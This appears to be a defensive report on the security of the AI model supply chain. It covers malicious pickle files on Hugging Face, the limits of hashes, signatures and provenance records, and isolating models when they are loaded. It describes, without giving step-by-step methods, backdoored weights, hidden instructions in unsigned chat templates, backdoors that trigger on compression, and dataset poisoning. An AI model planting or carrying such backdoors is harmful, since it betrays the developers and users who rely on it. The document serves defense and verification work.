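These models are clearly in wide use, but the figures give little indication of how many are dangerous. The one that appears most often in code, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. YOLO11 has the most derivatives, with 100, nearly a quarter of the total. It comes from the account of its developer, Ultralytics, and scanners often raise false alarms about YOLO models.

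The package count is also imprecise. Most of the 185 packages are container images, which can put a model directly into a company's live systems. But the team counted a package if its repository mentioned a flagged model, so the package itself may contain only the model's name or no reference to the model at all.

Few flagged models appear to have inherited their flags from a base model. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a base model, only 57 name one that is also flagged. Of the 419 derivatives of flagged models, 43 (about one in ten) are flagged. The true figures may be higher, because the data relies on uploaders to name the base model and some derivatives have no scan result. Still, one would expect low numbers if whoever saves a pickle file determines what is in it.

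Nguyen and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound on exposure. A search for exact names misses private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running. It also counts an example script that nobody runs the same as a busy online service. The results describe public code on GitHub, and companies may be more or less careful with their internal software.

### A classifier with 655,000 downloads

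The most widely referenced flagged model, apart from test models, is lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student. It judges whether a text expresses positive or negative feelings, and it has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when a program loads it. Nguyen and colleagues traced it through every part of their study:

- 594 references in 449 GitHub repositories, including the language-processing library Spark NLP;
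- 82 Spaces;
- 24 fine-tuned models, with 11,925 downloads between them;
- container images from five repositories.

The 24 derivatives account for about half of the downloads of all 419 in the study. Only four use safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older, pickle-based PyTorch format. Most had no scan result, but several carried warnings about the functions they import. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the vulnerability may have spread. Most of the derivatives inherited a risky format, but fine-tuning normally writes a new file, so this doesn't show that they inherited any attack code.

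It is also unclear whether the original contains an attack. The paper refers at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts", but the flag it cites is for the ability to run code, and the paper describes no harmful behavior by the classifier.

The container images in the paper's example are less worrying than they sound because they probably contain only the classifier's name, not its weights. Activepieces, a program for automating office tasks, names the classifier in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images built from that code. The file that names it is in TypeScript, a language for web software that isn't normally used to open Python's pickle files, so the plugin probably sends text to a copy of the model that runs elsewhere. If so, a takedown would disable this feature, whereas an image that contained the weights would keep working.

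If a Space loads the classifier, any attack code in the model runs on the Space's server, not on visitors' computers. Hidden behaviour in the model threatens visitors more directly.

### Four ways that programs use a model's name

To see what developers do with flagged models, the team replaced every flagged model's name in the 1,156 Python files with the same placeholder. Software then turned each file into a graph, a network of points that shows where the name goes and which functions receive it. An algorithm searched the graphs for the most frequent connections and found 809 patterns. The team removed those already contained in larger patterns and sorted the remaining 195 into four groups.

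| Pattern | What the program does with the name | Most files for one framework |
|---|---|---|
| Direct usage | passes it straight to a function that downloads or loads the model | 121 |
| Local propagation | stores it in a variable and uses it a few lines later | 115 |
| Method propagation | passes it through a function that the developer wrote | 5 |
| Condition-guarded propagation | uses it only if some condition is true | 34 |

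Direct usage is the easiest to find because the model's name and the loading function are on the same line. In the other patterns they can be far apart, so a tool that checks code for flagged models has to follow the name through the program. The conditions in the last group deal with practical matters rather than safety, such as which model to load or whether the cache already has a copy. None of the four patterns included a check of the file's hash or author.

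Nguyen and colleagues then examined how the programs loaded the models. They found 554 calls to functions that the flagged problem could affect, and judged 553 vulnerable. Of these, 533 involved formats such as pickle that can run code during loading, and the other 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow models with unsafe operations. Separately, 48 calls had trust_remote_code turned on.

The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger on an up-to-date machine. It includes 261 calls that either turned off an available protection or left it unset, and the paper doesn't report separate counts. PyTorch's restricted loader is now on by default, so a call that omits the setting may be safe. The 16 Keras calls in the count, which left safe mode unset, may be safe for the same reason. But 272 calls used functions that, according to the paper, have no such setting.

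None of the 289 models in this part of the study was flagged for a backdoor, so the results concern attack code. They don't show how far a poisoned checkpoint might spread or how developers would handle one.

### Warning people who already have the files

A hub can't easily contact everyone who has a malicious model. People can download public models from Hugging Face without an account, and the hub has no record of copies they pass on or get from other sites.

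According to Infosecurity Magazine, HiddenLayer advised victims in the Privacy Filter case to replace every password and access key stored on the affected machine, including SSH keys and tokens for cloud services. HiddenLayer also advised searching old network records for connections to the attackers' servers, which can reveal infected machines even if nobody remembers running the script.

Advice from different outsiders can conflict. After the November attacks, ThreatRoundup told readers to delete the five GGUF models. Cornelißen told companies to stop using the files but not to delete anything until they knew whether they needed it as evidence. ThreatRoundup's advice is reasonable for a home user, but a company that deletes the files immediately may find it harder to work out what happened.

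The software that loads a model could warn people more reliably than a news article. For ordinary software, tools such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's packages with lists of known flaws and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues write that models have no equivalent, and developers get no signal when a program loads a flagged one. They suggest that download functions show a warning or require approval first. Many frameworks use the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models, so changing those would protect users of many programs.

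A warning at download wouldn't reach people who already have the file in a cache or who got a copy from Ollama. To warn them, the loading program would have to check the file's hash against a list of known malicious files each time it ran, and platforms would have to share the same list.

The list would also have to be much stricter than Protect AI's database. If everyone who loaded YOLO11 saw a warning, developers would soon ignore it. A list of files that researchers have confirmed as malicious could be very short. Mir2k replaced the templates in its two files twice, so each existed in three versions, and timdedid's three files were identical. If each repository held a single model file, seven hashes would cover every version of the five November models.

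## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A list of hashes can identify known malicious files, but someone who wants to rely on a model also needs to know that they have the right one. They can pin a revision, compare a hash, verify the publisher's signature or read a signed record of how the model was made. These checks are listed from weakest to strongest as evidence of where the files came from, and none of them tests how the model behaves.

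### Pinning a revision

Unit 42 recommends that developers pin models. The pin needs to be a commit hash, because the model's owner can point a branch name such as "main" at new files at any time.

Pinning shows only that the program requested the same version as before. The user still has to trust the hub to send that version, and trust whoever reviewed it to have noticed anything harmful. Pinning protects against later uploads, including those by someone who registers an abandoned name, but not against a version that was already malicious when it was pinned.

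*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of machines, doesn't check the model files it downloads from a hub or a storage bucket. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore replace them.

### Comparing a hash

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a downloaded file has the expected hash, it is therefore byte-for-byte identical to the file used to calculate that hash.

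The user still has to trust the source of the expected hash. If the hash comes from the model's own page, an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A hash from the publisher's website, or one the user recorded after reviewing the files, is better. Even then, a match doesn't show that the file is safe, because the expected hash may have been computed from a malicious file.

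The check also covers the files only as they were when it ran. Kliukovkin points out that another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards. In KServe, the step that downloads the model doesn't run again when only the main program restarts, so a check built into that step wouldn't run again either.

Kliukovkin has proposed adding such a check to KServe and measured how much it would slow model delivery. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, but rereading the files afterwards added up to 53%.

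### Signing a list of files

A signature adds evidence of who approved the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer as well as the weights.
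2. It writes a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the list with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's software checks the signature against the publisher's public key or certificate.
5. It calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. The user should load the model only if they all match.

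If a signature check succeeds, the holder of the signing key approved exactly these files. The user has to trust that the publisher kept the key safe and know whose signature to expect. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their repository with their own key, and the check would have succeeded for everyone except users who required OpenAI's signature.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and leaving templates and configuration files unsigned. An attacker can then add hidden instructions to the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature when the model runs prevents this.

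### Signing with an account instead of a key

Publishers who sign with ordinary keys have to keep them secret for years, and users have to find the right public key. Sigstore, a service for signing software, avoids most of this by tying each signature to an online account. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, explain how a publisher uses it:

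1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. It typically expires after about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the list of hashes and sends the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The log returns a proof that it has recorded the entry, which the publisher includes with the model. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

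Sigstore designed its log so that anyone can add an entry but nobody can remove one without being detected. A developer who watches the log can notice a signature that nobody at their company meant to make. Users can also confirm that they have the same files as everyone else, which guards against a hub sending one victim a different version.

The log makes misuse visible only if somebody checks it. It doesn't prevent a thief from signing a model or show that a logged model is safe. Users must also trust the login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority not to give one person a certificate in another's name.

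### Which platforms sign or verify models

| Platform | Signing | What users can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NGC Catalog | Nvidia signs the models it publishes | a "Signed" badge, and the signature itself |
| Kaggle | a 2025 prototype signed models during upload | in the prototype, a status on the page and the signature itself |
| Hugging Face | authors can sign their commits, and some publishers sign their models | a mark beside verified commits, and any signature the publisher supplies |
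| ModelScope | none documented | no signature field in its public model records in May 2026 |
| Google's Model Garden | none documented for Hugging Face models | scan results, not signatures |

Nvidia has gone furthest in signing models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. An Nvidia white paper describes complete coverage only as an eventual goal. The white paper may be older, or the goal may include models that other companies publish in the catalogue.

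Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* shows that customers have to check signatures themselves. The company's serving software automatically compares the hashes of downloaded files, but to check a signature, the customer has to find the right version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate command. All three files come from Nvidia's servers, so a customer who kept an earlier copy of the certificate would be better protected if someone broke into those servers.

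The models that Nvidia shows with a "Signed" badge include Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature establishes that Nvidia published those files, but a user would need a signature or hash from Meta to check whether they match Meta's.

In a Kaggle prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors uploaded their models as usual, and the site automatically signed each one under its author's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF calls this an experiment and doesn't claim that Kaggle signs every model.

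Hugging Face lets authors sign commits with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that signatures are needed because an author can otherwise put somebody else's name on a commit. Two studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of the site's models used the feature. In a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that the website and a local check could give different results for the same commit because some authors' public keys were hard to find. Hugging Face had no common location for them at the time.

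Publishers can also sign their models without the hub's help. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has signed all its Command models on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). There appears to be no newer count of signed models for any large open hub, so the old figure of 2%, which covers only signed commits, is the best available.

### When someone else compresses the model

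When someone else compresses a developer's model into a GGUF file, the developer's signature can't verify the new file because its hash is different. The person who made the file can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the file came from the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone dishonest who converts a model can validly sign a backdoored file.

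A user could check the converter's work by compressing the original model again and comparing hashes. Debian, a version of Linux, has made an equivalent check possible for more than 96% of the packages in one release, so outsiders can confirm that those programs came from their published source code. Liu and Tsai examined whether users could do the same for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no GGUF weights.

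None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. For 148 of them, an outsider could at least obtain the source material. But none recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the compression program). GGUF has no field for this information, which partly explains why none recorded it.

These details matter because some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. In k-quant compression, that rounding difference can change the scale chosen for a group of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

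Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the compressed GGUF files of four repositories. Using only the model cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. When they also supplied the arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact compression used for each block of weights, seven of eight files matched on ordinary PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Verifying GGUF files therefore looks achievable if converters agree on settings and publish them.

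Even an exact match wouldn't expose the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, in which the original weights are designed to become harmful when compressed. An honest converter would produce the harmful file, and a user who repeated the conversion to check it would get the same file.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

A model's users can't easily inspect the data it was trained on or the software that produced it (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). A provenance record can list both, along with the base model and the training steps. If the record has a valid signature, users know who vouches for it and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

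Anyone who relies on a provenance record has to trust whoever wrote it. A training service that records its own steps is a better source than a developer who fills in a form afterwards, but a compromised training machine can produce a false record. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking it at every later step, and notes that the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. A truthful record can also describe a poisoned model, since it may give the correct hash of a dataset without showing that 250 of its documents are poisoned.

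An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets and base model. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposed one so that people could trace a fault in a data source to the models that used it, which is still its clearest use. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset can search its bills of materials for affected models, if somebody filled them in correctly.

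CycloneDX, a format for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, goes further by recording hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression program. According to Liu and Tsai, neither requires a record linking a compressed file to the calibration data used to make it. OpenSSF's account of the Kaggle experiment lists bills of materials among future plans.

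Tools that automatically record how a model was trained are mostly at the research stage. Sigstore developers built a proof of concept that trains a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and generates a record of how the model file was made. *Atlas* (2025) proposes records that cover a model's whole life cycle, backed by public logs and special hardware.

The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof that a certain training run on certain data produced the weights. Some methods require the developer to hand over the whole dataset, which most companies would refuse. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that these proofs were very large or slow to produce, and that nobody had made them practical for large models.

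One proposal is for a developer to publish a commitment, a short value calculated from the whole training set. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in that set without revealing the rest. If researchers found 250 poisoned web pages, for example, the developer could show that none of them was included. This requires someone to know which pages to check, and a dishonest developer could still commit to a clean dataset and train on another.

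### One signed model and three attackers

Suppose a company called Alder publishes a coding model on a hub. It signs every file using its company login, publishes the hashes on its website, and supplies a provenance record signed by its training service. A customer has pinned a revision and knows what Alder's signature should look like.

In the first case, one of Alder's developers trains a backdoor into the model before the company signs it. In the second, a thief uses Alder's hub account to upload a poisoned version. In the third, a mirror site offers the genuine weights with an altered chat template.

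| Check | Alder's developer planted a backdoor | A thief uploads through Alder's account | A mirror alters the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned revision | no alarm | no alarm, but the customer stays on the old version | no alarm unless the program also checks hashes |
| Hashes from Alder's website | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Alder's signature | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Provenance record | no alarm | alarm | alarm if the record covers the template |

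In the first case every check gives a correct result. Alder published the model, nobody changed the files, and Alder's service trained it. Insiders sometimes interfere with training. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports that ByteDance dismissed an intern for doing so in 2024. The customer would have to find the backdoor by examining the model or its behaviour, and those methods have limits. The signature is still good evidence for an investigation, because Alder can't plausibly claim the file came from somebody else.

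The thief in the second case can replace the model, its card and any hashes on the hub, but can't sign as Alder without breaking into the company's login system. The thief can leave the signature out, so the customer sees the problem only if their software refuses unsigned models. If the hub signs every upload automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype, the thief's model gets a valid signature in Alder's name. Alder could still find the unexpected entry in the public log, perhaps after some customers had loaded the model.

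The altered template is the easiest to detect, because changing one character gives the file a new hash. But if Alder had signed only the weights, the signature would still be valid and the hidden instructions would reach the model. The customer also has to get the hashes from Alder, because the mirror can publish a matching hash for its own file.

### The case for signing, and objections to it

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should adopt signing now because attackers already exploit the lack of it. They cite, among other cases, a researcher who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Some people can change hundreds of models, so a single leaked token can put many at risk. They accept that no technical measure will stop every lookalike or piece of malware, so they aim to make tampering easier to detect.

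They also present the opposing view, which is that open models have more urgent problems, the tools are still changing too quickly, and any workable solution would cost too much. To answer the last point, they timed their own signing software on a server with 128 virtual processors:

| Model | Size of files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
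| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

For the larger models, hashing took nearly all the time, and the signature itself added about half a second. Checking a signature took about six milliseconds on top of the hashing. A home computer would be slower, but training or even downloading such models takes much longer. The time required is therefore a weak objection to signing an ordinary release.

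Signatures are harder to manage for models that change often. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning changes only some of a model's weights, and that a running system may combine a base model, adapters and prompt templates from several organisations. Each change would need a new signature, and the user would have to decide which signers to trust for each part.

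Low adoption is the more serious objection. The Python Package Index, the main registry for Python software, once accepted optional PGP signatures. Few package authors used them, users couldn't verify many of the signatures, and the registry dropped the feature in 2023. Hugging Face's experience with GPG, which follows the PGP standard, has been similar, so another optional feature would probably have the same result. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires signatures.

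Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs make signing the default for uploads, which would solve much of the problem on the publishers' side, but someone still has to check the signatures. In public code, most developers don't verify the models they load, and Kliukovkin describes checking when a model is served as still manual. Signing would protect far more people if the loading library checked signatures automatically and refused models that failed.

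### Keeping a private copy and loading it in isolation

Companies don't have to wait for the hubs. They can follow Unit 42's advice to keep a checked copy of their own in five steps:

1. Download a pinned revision to an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys.
2. Check the publisher's signature if there is one, or compare the hashes with the publisher's website.
3. Scan the files, read the Python code and the chat template, and test the exact file that will go into use.
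4. Copy the approved files to storage that very few people can change, and record their hashes somewhere else.
5. Let servers load models only from that storage, and check the hashes each time.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends checksums or signatures, safe loading settings and testing in an isolated environment before a model goes into production.

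A private copy can also make large models start faster. In Kliukovkin's tests, KServe took 40.7 minutes to start another copy of a 140 GB model when it had to download the files again. It took 11.7 seconds when the model was packaged as a container image and already stored on the machine. The first download of the image took up to twice as long as a plain download. The packaging also lets a cluster check the image's signature before starting the model, although current tools need custom configuration for this.

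The review can miss things, so the model should also run in a container with read-only model files, no passwords and narrow permissions. Servers that load from a private copy don't need to contact Hugging Face, so a company can block that connection. A program like the credential stealer in the fake Llama model would then find few secrets and be unable to reach its author's repository.

An agent needs more access than this to do its work, and each permission adds another way for hidden behaviour to cause harm. The company can allow connections only to the services the agent uses and require a person to approve payments or changes to live systems. If the model writes code, somebody should review it before it leaves the container.
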